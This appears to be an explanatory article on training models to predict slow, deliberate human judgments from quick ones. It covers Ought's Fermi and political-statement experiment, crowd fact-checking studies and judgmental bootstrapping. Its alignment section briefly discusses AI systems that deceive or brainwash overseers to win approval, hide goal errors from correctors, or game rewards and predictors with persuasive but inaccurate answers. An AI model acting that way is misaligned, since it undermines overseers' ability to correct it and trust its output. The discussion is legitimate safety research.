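# Training AI to predict slow, deliberate human judgments from fast ones

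## Fast judgments, slow judgments and the idea of predicting one from the other

People often change their answer to a question when they have more time. A student writing a thesis on recent Chinese history can watch thirty seconds of a video lecture and say whether it looks useful. After five hours of tracking down the lecturer's sources, the same student may find that a lecture which sounded authoritative is full of errors. The two answers sometimes agree, for example when the lecture has no audible sound. The careful answer is more reliable but takes six hundred times as long. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce the problem of training a model to estimate careful answers when they are scarce and quick ones are plentiful.

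A *fast judgment* is a person's answer after seconds or a few minutes, without research or discussion. A *slow judgment*, or *verdict*, is the answer a person or panel reaches after extended thought, research or discussion. Juries, hiring committees, doctors after a full examination and reviewers of academic papers all produce verdicts. The distinction between fast and slow judgments resembles psychologists' distinction between intuition and reasoning, but Evans and colleagues treated the two distinctions as separate, because a person can do some analysis within thirty seconds.

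A *label* is a judgment that researchers attach to a case to train or test a model. The *predictor* estimates the verdict for cases that nobody has deliberated on. It is usually a trained model, but it can also be a group of paid forecasters. When the verdict is used to steer an AI system, the *overseer* is the person or group whose considered judgment the system should satisfy.

### The scheme

Machine learning works best with a great many labels, but nobody will collect millions of them if each one takes five hours of fact-checking to find the errors in a lecture. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought, a research organisation that ran the 2018 project with Owain Evans's group at Oxford, proposes collecting many quick labels and few slow ones. The algorithm treats the quick labels as noisy evidence and has to predict the slow judgments. The procedure has six steps.

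1. Choose the cases, which should resemble those on which the predictor will later work.
2. Collect fast signals on all of them. These can be guesses with a stated confidence, or the clicks, likes and shares that people leave behind anyway.
3. Deliberate properly on a few cases, picked at random so that they represent the rest.
4. Train the predictor on all of this material, with the verdict as its target.
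5. Let it estimate the verdict for every remaining case.
6. Draw some of those remaining cases at random, hold real deliberations on them and compare. These cases are the *audit sample*.

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop talk, shows the data as a grid of questions, people and thinking times, with most cells empty. In his example, a judge named Alice considers whether a political statement is true. She gives a probability after each of four lengths of time, and then a verdict after long research.

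| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut the Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the last statement, Alice's guess after twenty seconds already equals her verdict, so a predictor that learns to recognise such cases doesn't need her research. On Romney, her guesses drift towards the verdict, so even a one-minute answer helps. The Keynesian question is harder to predict because she is at 50% after nine minutes and moves only after the long deliberation. Her guesses there show that she is unsure, but not where she will end up.

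Other people's guesses can help predict a person's slow judgment. In the slides, a second judge, Bob, puts the Romney statement at 70% while Alice's estimate is falling to zero. The target is still Alice's verdict, and Bob's answers matter only so far as they help predict it. Film recommendation systems also predict one viewer's rating from those of similar viewers.

Evans also distinguished two uses of fast judgments. During training, they make up for the shortage of slow judgments. At prediction time, they give the model the result of some human thinking, because a person has already looked at the new case for twenty seconds. A model that relies on this second use cannot make predictions about cases no human has seen.

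The time saved by collecting fast guesses depends on how well they predict slow verdicts. If a team has 1,000 hours of people's time and each verdict takes five hours, it can collect 200 verdicts. Giving up ten of them would free fifty hours, enough for 3,000 one-minute guesses. An even split of the time would give 100 verdicts and 30,000 guesses, but if the guesses turned out to be nearly worthless, the team would have lost half its good labels for little gain. Evans and colleagues thought a mixture of guesses and verdicts would often work best, because people usually have a usable answer at any moment and improve it gradually, and because they can state how confident they are. Long calculations are an exception, since there may be no answer until the last step.

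Testing the predictor uses up slow verdicts that could otherwise help train it. If the team holds back fifty verdicts and the predictor gets ten wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to a third. To know the error rate to within a few percentage points, the team has to use most of its verdicts for testing.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Paul Christiano, who worked extensively on it in the 2010s, proposed that a system should estimate how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest estimate, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. He called such systems *approval-directed agents*.

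Christiano expected approval-directed agents to make mild mistakes. If the overseer rates carelessly, the system does lazy work, and somebody notices. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it. But approval also limits performance, because the system takes only actions whose merit the overseer can see. In chess, it would play the moves that look good to the overseer, even if other moves were more likely to win.

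Steven Byrnes, who regards most of Christiano's wider programme as a dead end, defends this part of it in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). A system that maximises the approval it will receive in future has an incentive to deceive or brainwash the overseer. A system that evaluates each plan by the overseer's present judgment would reject a plan to brainwash the overseer, because the overseer dislikes that plan now. But no person could check every plan. People consider several plans a second on an ordinary day, and Byrnes estimates that an AI system would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned predictor has to replace the overseer in these evaluations. Byrnes asks what happens when the predictor's judgments differ from the overseer's, but he does not answer the question.

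The kind of approval the predictor estimates also matters. Evans contrasted the approval an action would earn after, say, five days of thought with substitutes that are easier to obtain, such as quick human judgments, advertising revenue or a stock price. Developers will find the substitutes easier to train on, and at first the results may be good by the slow standard too, because the two correlate. Evans expected them to diverge eventually. He therefore argued that training on slow judgments has to compete with training on the substitutes, which means producing a system that runs at a similar speed, using a training set of similar size, and not taking twenty times as long. Researchers are still developing methods based on approval of single actions. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a recent one, MONA, which trains a system on a person's sense of whether each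 action is generally good, to stop it from gaming its rewards over many steps.

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* tries to define approval after reflection. A person has a few days to answer a question, with all their normal tools and an oracle. The oracle immediately answers any other question with the considered judgment the person would have reached by the same process. The definition is deliberately circular. Let J be the oracle's answers and R(J) the answers the person reaches while consulting it. When R(J) = J, more reflection changes nothing, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If the answers may be partly random, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, but not that it is good. For example, an answer that induced every reader to repeat it would also be stable, though Christiano thought so extreme a case unlikely.

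To put this into practice, he imagined a very strong predictor that handles 99% of questions alone by estimating what the person would have concluded, while the person judges the remaining 1%. If each verdict takes five hours, the person spends three minutes per question on average. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* adds that overseers who review only a few decisions can think for longer about each. The oracle is also an early form of amplification, in which a person consults many copies of a model on parts of a question.

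### The truth and the verdict

A model that predicts slow judgments is trained to match what a particular person would conclude, which can differ from what is true. Christiano's example is the exact weight of Mars. Someone who deliberates for days without the relevant measurements will get it wrong, and a perfect predictor of that person will give the same wrong answer.

Evans gave two reasons for predicting deliberate judgments rather than the truth itself. Many of the judgments that matter depend on preferences, so no fact settles them. Even for political fact-checking, the available labels are expert rulings, some of which are mistaken. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell take a similar position about values in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argue that, whether or not some actions are objectively good, nobody can currently provide objective goodness as a training target,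 whereas people can give their opinions. They add that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best, and so may produce errors that sound plausible.

Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even after unlimited reflection, so it matters whose judgment the AI is trained to predict. More time also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Christiano remarks that a four-year-old's considered view of political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes that adults are different, because they know to ask how they should approach a question. But a commenter on the forum post *Deliberation as a method to find the actual preferences of humans* thinks that a person who deliberates alone is highly likely to get stuck or go badly wrong.

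### Measuring a predictor

*Mean squared error* is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the value it should have matched. For n cases with verdicts v and predictions p, it is

(1/n) × Σ (v − p)²

and lower is better. If Alice's verdict is that a statement is 80% likely to be true and the predictor said 60%, the case contributes 0.2², or 0.04.

Scores on this measure depend on whether predictions are compared with facts or with people's slow judgments. Against facts, where the right value is 0 or 1, always answering 50% scores 0.25. Against slow judgments it does better, because many of them are near 50%. In the 2018 experiment it scored 0.137 on political statements. Evans and colleagues also tried a "clairvoyant" rule, which used the fact-checkers' ruling on each statement and predicted that every person would agree with it with full confidence. It scored 0.242,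 much worse than always answering 50%. Another rule used the ruling to predict the typical answer people give to true or to false statements. It scored 0.112, better than any algorithm without access to the ruling. Knowing the truth therefore helps predict slow judgments, provided that the prediction also allows for how unsure people remain.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often predictions come true. As Ought explained to the volunteers on its quiz site, things a person judges 90% likely should happen about 90% of the time. Calibration alone is of limited use. If a panel upholds 60% of complaints, a predictor that answers 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in distinguishing one complaint from another. Calibration is more useful when people decide which cases to leave to the machine, since a calibrated prediction of 55% is in effect a signal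 for *escalation*, meaning real human deliberation.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a predictor is trained on and the cases people use it for. In an extreme version that Christiano encountered, the predictor would learn from randomly generated questions. Nearly all random strings are meaningless, so it could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still fail on every question that makes sense. His remedy was to have the predictor generate its own training questions by guessing what people would ask. Ought wanted predictors that stay calibrated under such shifts, so that on unfamiliar cases they request guidance or take an action known to be safe.

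### Four ways a prediction can fail

The verdict may be noisy. Two panels with the same evidence can disagree, and one person can decide differently on different days. This noise sets a maximum score for any predictor, the *accuracy ceiling*. A team that has not measured the ceiling cannot tell whether a low score comes from a poor predictor or an inconsistent panel. Measuring it requires a second deliberation on the same case.

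New cases may differ from the old ones. Lectures change in subject and style, and political statements refer to events that no training example covered. An audit sample of current cases can detect these changes, which a test on held-back old cases will miss.

A model trained to predict slow judgments may have learned to copy the fast ones instead. Suppose the two agree in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A model that only copies the fast judgment scores 90%, but it is wrong in all 100 *disagreement cases*, the only ones in which deliberation changed the answer. An audit of 50 random cases would include about five of these.

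Finally, developers may optimise against the predictor, either by using its estimate as a *reward signal*, the score that another model is trained to raise, or by searching thousands of candidate answers for the one with the highest predicted approval. Christiano saw this risk in his own scheme, where an exhaustive search can find an answer that is very persuasive but inaccurate. The search favours answers that the predictor overrates, and an audit sample drawn before the search will contain few of them.

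## Ought's experiment with Fermi estimates and political statements

Ought and Evans's group at Oxford tried the scheme on people twice, first with paid workers in 2017 and then with volunteers. Evans and colleagues analysed the volunteers' answers in their July 2018 report. The best algorithms predicted slow judgments somewhat better than a constant answer of 50%, but the team had hoped for much more. They mainly blamed their dataset, which they thought was unlikely to be a good test of predictors.

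### Two tasks with known answers

Fermi estimation means working out a rough figure from what one already knows. Volunteers judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. Some questions needed a single fact, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others involved multiplying unrelated quantities, for example whether the population of Moscow times the smaller angle, in degrees, between the hands of a clock at 1:45 is less than 15 million. The team did not let people look up the numbers because that would have made the task trivial.

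In the political task, volunteers could search the web while judging whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true. The statements came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, whose rulings served as the right answers. One was Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. In both tasks, people chose one of 20 probabilities and tried to minimise its squared error against the right answer.

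Evans and colleagues wanted tasks with right answers because these allowed extra experiments, such as the "clairvoyant" rules. They also wanted tasks that no algorithm of the time could solve outright. A good predictor would then have to be confident only where it had learned a pattern and stay near 50% elsewhere.

Each person answered every question three times. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds in which they could revise it (the "medium" judgment), and another 180 seconds for the slow one. For political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The slow judgment came after at most four and a quarter minutes on Fermi questions and eight minutes on political statements, far less than the days of thought that Evans had in mind as the eventual target. People could stop early, so the "slow" judgment on an easy question might take less than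 thirty seconds.

The volunteers came through social media to a site called ThinkAgain, which offered them feedback on their calibration. The team had found paid workers hard to motivate. Every payment scheme they considered either let people answer 50% every time or tempted them to look up the Fermi answers.

| | Fermi questions | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
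| Volunteers | 619 | 594 |
| Different questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median number of questions per volunteer | 5 | 5 |

A third of these judgments are slow, which is about 2.6 per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement. Many statements therefore have a slow judgment from only one person. An algorithm that predicts one person's judgment from other people's answers to the same question had very little data to use.

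The team also started a third task, in which machine-learning researchers rated how useful academic papers were for their own work. The team chose this question over whether a conference should accept the paper so that there would be no right answer and people would differ for good reasons. Of the three tasks, this one was closest to the judgments the scheme was designed for. Too few researchers took part, and the team did not analyse their answers in the report.

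### What the paid pilot had already shown

The 2017 pilot used 500 questions per task, half of them true, and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker answered four times, with a longer time limit each time. According to Evans, accuracy on the Fermi estimates rose from 59% after five seconds to 79% after 320 seconds. On political statements it rose only from 56% after twenty seconds to 65% after nine minutes, and even the best fifth of the workers stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

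As workers took more time, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On political statements, their squared error tended to rise, because squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Workers rarely moved their estimates from one side of 50% to the other. In the political task, 12% did so in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the last. Most workers also used far less time than they were allowed.

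Evans used the pilot to test how to divide a fixed amount of human time between quick and slower judgments. Models trained on about two quick judgments for every slower one did better than models trained on about ten, and he concluded that giving people time to research or calculate helps the predictor. The result is weak, with 500 questions per task, but it is some evidence against collecting quick judgments almost exclusively.

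### The prediction problem

Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gives to question q at stage t, where t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. The algorithm produces an estimate ĥ(q, u, 2) of the slow judgment. Over the set T of question-user pairs held back for testing, its score is

(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

which is the mean squared error against the person's own slow judgment.

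Volunteers who gave a fast judgment nearly always gave a slow one too. To simulate a dataset in which slow judgments are scarce, the team masked (deleted) many of them from the training data. Under light masking, 60% of question-user pairs kept only the fast judgment, 30% kept the fast and medium ones, and 10% kept all three. Under heavy masking, the shares were 90%, 7% and 3%. Based on the counts above, heavy masking leaves fewer than 190 slow judgments for training on Fermi questions and fewer than 80 on political statements.

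The team also had to keep the algorithms from inferring a person's slow judgment from the one just before it. For each pair of user and question in the test set, they deleted the user's medium judgment, and in 80% of cases the fast judgment as well. In those cases, the algorithm had to rely on other people's answers to the question and the user's answers to other questions.

The researchers drew the test set at random from all the data, so the same users and questions could appear in training. An algorithm could do well by filling gaps in a grid of users and questions it had mostly seen. The experiment doesn't test predictions on new questions, the case an overseer would most want covered.

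### The algorithms and their scores

Three of the approaches come from *collaborative filtering*, a family of methods used to recommend films. To apply them, the team treated one person at three different speeds as three people, so Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes had separate rows in the data.

- *K-nearest neighbours* looks for the people whose answers on shared questions were most alike and averages what they said about the new one.
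- *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) describes every person and every question by a short list of numbers, fitted so that combining the two lists reproduces the known answers, and then uses them to fill in the missing ones.
- *Neural collaborative filtering* also learns lists of numbers, but a neural network turns them into a whole sequence of judgments over time. A linear version forces the judgments to change at a constant rate.

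*Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression* pools all the judgments on a question and fits a line through them over time, ignoring who answered and what the question is about. It is hierarchical because it fits all the questions together, so the general pattern helps fit the line for a question with few answers.

Evans and colleagues compared these with the two clairvoyant rules and with a constant 50%. The table gives the mean squared errors.

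| | Political, no masking | Political, heavy masking | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Truth with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
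| Average answer given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Taking the square root of these numbers makes them easier to judge. On political statements, always predicting 50% misses the volunteer's slow judgment by about 37 percentage points, and the best model under heavy masking misses by about 36. The Fermi results are better, with errors of 31 points without masking and 33 with heavy masking, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%.

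On political statements, removing 97% of the slow judgments raised the lowest error only from 0.123 to 0.127. This is weak evidence that fast judgments can replace slow ones, because even before the removal the best model was only slightly more accurate than always predicting 50%. The team had expected the neural method to do well because it can represent both people and questions, but on Fermi questions it barely beat that baseline, and under heavy masking it only matched it. A regression that used neither the identity of the person answering nor the text of the question did as well as any other method, but it would have no basis for predicting answers to a question nobody had yet answered.

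Two members of the team, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, then tried to predict slow judgments by hand from the training data. Ought reported that they did about as well as the simple models and found the task very hard. So the algorithms probably hadn't missed any pattern that people could easily see.

### Why knowing the truth did worse than guessing 50%

On political statements, predicting the true answer with full confidence gives nearly double the error of always predicting 50%. If a volunteer's final probability for the correct answer is p, the squared error is (1 − p)² for the full-confidence rule and (p − 0.5)² for the constant. The first minus the second is 0.75 − p, so full confidence has the lower error only if volunteers put more than 75% on the correct answer on average. The scores imply averages of about 64% in the political task and 67% in the Fermi task.

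Because squared error is symmetrical, the rule's error of 0.242 is also the error of the volunteers' slow judgments against PolitiFact's rulings. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so by this measure the volunteers' final answers were hardly better, even after up to eight minutes with a search engine. Evans and colleagues write that slow judgments on true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. Answers in that range have a squared error of at most 0.16, so a sizeable minority of answers must have been confidently wrong, much as in the pilot.

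This makes the verdict a doubtful target. No volunteer answered the same question twice under the same conditions, so we don't know how repeatable their mistakes were or what the highest possible accuracy on this dataset is. Errors of 0.12 may or may not be close to the best possible.

### The team's diagnosis, and what language models change

One of three faults Evans and colleagues found in the data was that the fast and slow judgments were too alike, since many people began at 50% and became more confident with time, and those who started out confident rarely changed their estimates. The team's remedy was a task that needs more thought and research, where a little extra work gives a slightly better answer. People avoid extra work that is unlikely to help unless someone pays them well.

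The team also could not tell the Fermi volunteers apart by skill. They ranked the volunteers by their scores on a random half of the data and looked at how each group did on the other half. The best two-thirds might all have been equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on stable differences between people, so it had nothing to use. More answers per person, practice questions and clearer wording would reduce the noise. The answers also carried little information, since people gave 95–100% on easy questions and 50–55% on hard ones. The team suggested asking for richer answers, such as a number or a written review, or asking about matters of taste on which people differ, such as what somebody got out of a non-fiction book.

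The remaining problem was that the models could not use the question text. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of 2018 overfitted, memorising the training examples instead of learning from them. Evans and colleagues proposed collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, but doubted whether this would work for predicting slow judgments. Another option was to choose a task on which pre-trained language models already did well.

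Stronger language models now provide this last remedy, since they can already read a political claim and guess whether people will find it easy. They also weaken the team's objection that written answers would make the modelling harder. But they don't help with a task in which thinking longer barely changes people's minds, or with volunteers whose answers vary as much from noise as from real differences between them. Those problems come from collecting human judgments, so they remain even with a better model.

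Knowing the truth much better would also help less than one might expect. On Ought's political data, the rule that predicts the average answer given the truth had an error of 0.112, compared with 0.127 for the best model under heavy masking. On the Fermi questions with nothing masked, the regression on other volunteers' answers had a lower error than that rule, 0.098 compared with 0.111.

Current models cannot yet reproduce every PolitiFact ruling from memory. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Even with reasoning and web search, they were reliable only when the researchers gave them selected evidence.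 This test is harder than Ought's true-or-false version, and the distinction between neighbouring labels is partly a matter of editorial taste. But many of the rulings have been online for years, and some models may have been trained on them.

Few people seem to have used Ought's data since. The code, the answers and a script for generating more Fermi questions are still public in Ought's repository, which has ten stars. A different team later published *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), a benchmark of 928 Fermi problems gathered from web pages, quizzes and competitions. It pairs each problem with supporting facts and a small program that computes the answer, but it does not record how people's estimates change with time.

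Ought put further work on hold. It judged that the project had taken a great deal of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for little scientific gain. The project had always been meant as preparation for distillation, and Ought preferred to wait for data from its own experiments in splitting questions into parts, because lessons from Fermi questions and political claims might not carry over.

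### Can a crowd of quick raters match a fact-checker?

A single volunteer's answer was a poor predictor of PolitiFact's ruling. Averaging many people's answers often works better because their errors partly cancel. In 2021, two teams tested whether crowds of laypeople could do the work of professional fact-checkers and reached opposite conclusions.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the articles, spending up to half an hour on each. 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles based only on the headline and opening lines, taking an average of 36 seconds per rating. The Mechanical Turk ratings are the fast judgments, and the fact-checkers' ratings are the standard for evaluating them.

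The ratings of two fact-checkers correlated at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a politically balanced group of eight lay raters judged each article and also saw the publisher's name, their average rating correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 could be chance. With 22 raters, the correlation reached 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match professionals, at a cost of about 90 cents per article for ten raters.

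The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the crowd is compared with the average of three fact-checkers. Averaging removes some of their individual quirks, so any sensible ratings will agree better with the average than with one fact-checker. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, measured this effect with four journalists. One journalist's ratings correlated at 0.65 with another's, and at 0.73 with the average of the other three. By that standard, a crowd at 0.66 does somewhat worse than an extra fact-checker, though that is still impressive for 36 seconds of reading.

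The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy ceiling, which Ought lacked. All three fact-checkers chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of the articles, and all three differed on 8.7%. They agreed less on political articles than on others. Allen and colleagues had discussed a trial batch with them and found that the disagreements came from reasoning, not slips. A crowd of 26 classified the articles correctly 82.6% of the time where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% where they were not. On the articles that split the fact-checkers, a different panel would have sided with the crowd in some of the cases counted as errors. Allen and colleagues concluded that nobody should train a model on a single fact-checker's ratings as though they were the truth.

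In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test. They had professionals and ordinary people rate 135 popular articles from low-quality news sources within 72 hours of publication, and collected 12,883 lay evaluations. Their benchmark was how often one professional agreed with the most common answer among the other professionals.

In *A Modest Ox*, a commentary on the study, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report that professionals matched one another 72.8% of the time. Crowds whose members simply voted stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Adding machine learning mostly didn't help. Two of the methods reached 68%, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using ten with high political knowledge, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the same articles.

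The team concluded that neither crowds nor models built on crowds reach professional level. The evidence is fairly clear for simple voting but less clear for the two best learned models, because a gap of 1.4 points amounts to at most two articles out of 135. The real gap may be larger, though, since the best of several methods usually looks better than it is.

Sanderson and Tucker offer three reasons for the difference between the studies:

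- Facebook's set included mainstream outlets, and in their own unpublished work lay people judged mainstream articles much better than articles from low-quality sources.
- Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so the facts had settled. Godel and colleagues' raters saw theirs while the story was new, often before anybody had checked it.
- Godel and colleagues showed people the whole article instead of the headline and opening lines, and this too can change how well people judge it.

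The scores also differ. Godel and colleagues counted matches with a category, while Allen and colleagues' main result compares averages on a scale, which gives some credit for near misses.

The age of the articles seems to matter most for anyone who wants predictions about new cases, because a platform has to decide about current stories.

Resnick and colleagues had one set of raters judge 368 articles from both collections. Four journalists researched every article. Lay people rated the articles in one of three ways: after reading the article, after also searching for evidence themselves, or after reading links that others had found. To keep the comparison fair, the team scored both crowds and journalists on how well they predicted another journalist's judgment. The table shows how many lay raters it took to match one, two or three journalists.

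| | One journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 7.7 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Reading and searching | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Reading links others found | 3.8 | 13.6 | more than 54 |

Without research, a crowd of eight lay people matches one journalist, but a crowd of 54 does not match two. Resnick and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a rating is the truth, plus an offset that the whole group shares, plus the individual's noise. A larger crowd averages out the noise but not the offset. Searching seems to reduce both. The mistakes of people who searched separately were also more independent than those of people who read the same links, which is probably why crowds of separate searchers kept improving with size.

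Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read, so the searchers may have done better partly because they were more conscientious. All the articles were at least three weeks old when the raters saw them, so the study can't establish how well crowds judge fresh news.

Among people who searched, it took about two liberals, or between five and six conservatives, to predict a journalist's verdict as well as another journalist did. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether conservatives knew less about the articles or whether the journalists shared a liberal bias. If the journalists did share one, a model trained on their verdicts would learn it, and testing the model against more journalists would not reveal it.

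### Crowds and chatbots in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and switch to crowd-written notes (*Community Notes*, 2025). According to the literature review in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), several studies found crowds about as accurate as experts, but the people who write the notes frequently use professional fact-checks as sources. The notes are therefore not a clean substitute for professional fact-checking, and they might get worse if fewer professionals were at work.

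In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies. They found that community checking is faster and easier to scale, while professionals are generally more trusted, and they recommend combining the two. The *Hyperactive Minority* review, however, reports that people trust community notes more than labels from a central fact-checker.

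A model trained on professional fact-checkers' verdicts also inherits their choice of cases. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares how often different systems call a claim true. In an archive of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations, the share was 8.0%. For posts that users had asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to check, 27.3% of Community Notes judged the post not misleading, and 51.4% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "true". Fact-checkers choose claims that are checkable, prominent and spreading, and these are mostly false or misleading. A predictor that never answered "true" would agree with 92% of the archive's verdicts but be useless for the questions people put to Grok. Because the archive and the posts contain different claims, the archive's low share of "true" verdicts points to a distribution shift and does not show that fact-checkers are stricter than Grok or the note writers.

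Many people now ask chatbots for such verdicts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks that users on X made to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Compared with that 64.0% rather than with 100%, the chatbots are closer to professional level, though still significantly below it.

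The versions of Grok that developers use through its programming interface did better than the public version, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. A test of the developers' versions would therefore have missed errors that users of the public version were seeing.

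## Statistical models of clinicians and admissions committees

Ought's algorithms had to predict answers without access to the text of the questions. Psychologists in the 1960s worked on an easier version of the problem. Each case was a short row of numbers, such as a patient's scores on a personality test, and one expert could judge hundreds of them. A simple equation fitted to an expert's judgments reproduced them fairly well and was often more accurate than the expert.

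The method is *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the resampling technique also called bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of these inputs, or *cues*, as close as possible to the expert's forecasts. It does not use what actually happened to the patient or applicant.

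An older line of research did fit equations to outcomes. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with clinicians, and the formulas were as accurate or more accurate. But many experts work where nobody records outcomes reliably. Lewis Goldberg gave the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally learns what happened. Bootstrapping was meant for people in that position, and an overseer whose judgments can't be checked against outcomes is in a similar position.

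### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire scored on several scales. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each one as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, in roughly equal numbers. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scales separated the two groups. If they were right, adding up the scores should work badly.

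For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression equation that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scale scores. He then correlated both the psychologist's ratings and the equation's output with the actual diagnoses. Of the 29 equations, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. None of the other four psychologists had a correlation more than about 0.01 higher than their equation's.

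| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Simple formula using five scales | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
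| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

The equations won often but by little, 0.31 against 0.28 in the typical case.

An equation with 11 weights can pick up quirks of the cases it is fitted to, so Goldberg also fitted the equations to some of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The equations still beat the psychologists in 86% of comparisons when fitted to half the profiles, 79% when fitted to 123, and 72% when fitted to 86. On the 200 patients from the site where the psychologists were most accurate, equations fitted to 33 profiles beat them in 62% of comparisons. So about a hundred judgments from one expert are enough for a modest gain when a case consists of 11 numbers. A team could collect twice that many five-hour verdicts in 1,000 hours.

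These new cases closely resembled the old ones, because Goldberg split a single pool of profiles by taking every second profile, every third, and so on. He did not fit equations at one hospital and apply them at another. The results varied by site. At one site, with 181 patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the equation scored 0.13.

### The lens model

Goldberg explained the result with the *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Both the truth and the expert's judgment depend on the same cues, and the expert sees the truth only through them. In the version that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, the equation is

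r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
- R_e is environmental predictability, the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them.
- G is the matching index, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcome does.
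- C is unmodelled skill. Each weighted sum leaves something unexplained, in the outcome and in the ratings, and C is the correlation between these two remainders.

Replacing the judge with the fitted equation makes consistency perfect, so R_s becomes 1 and the second term disappears. The model's accuracy is then

r_m = G × R_e

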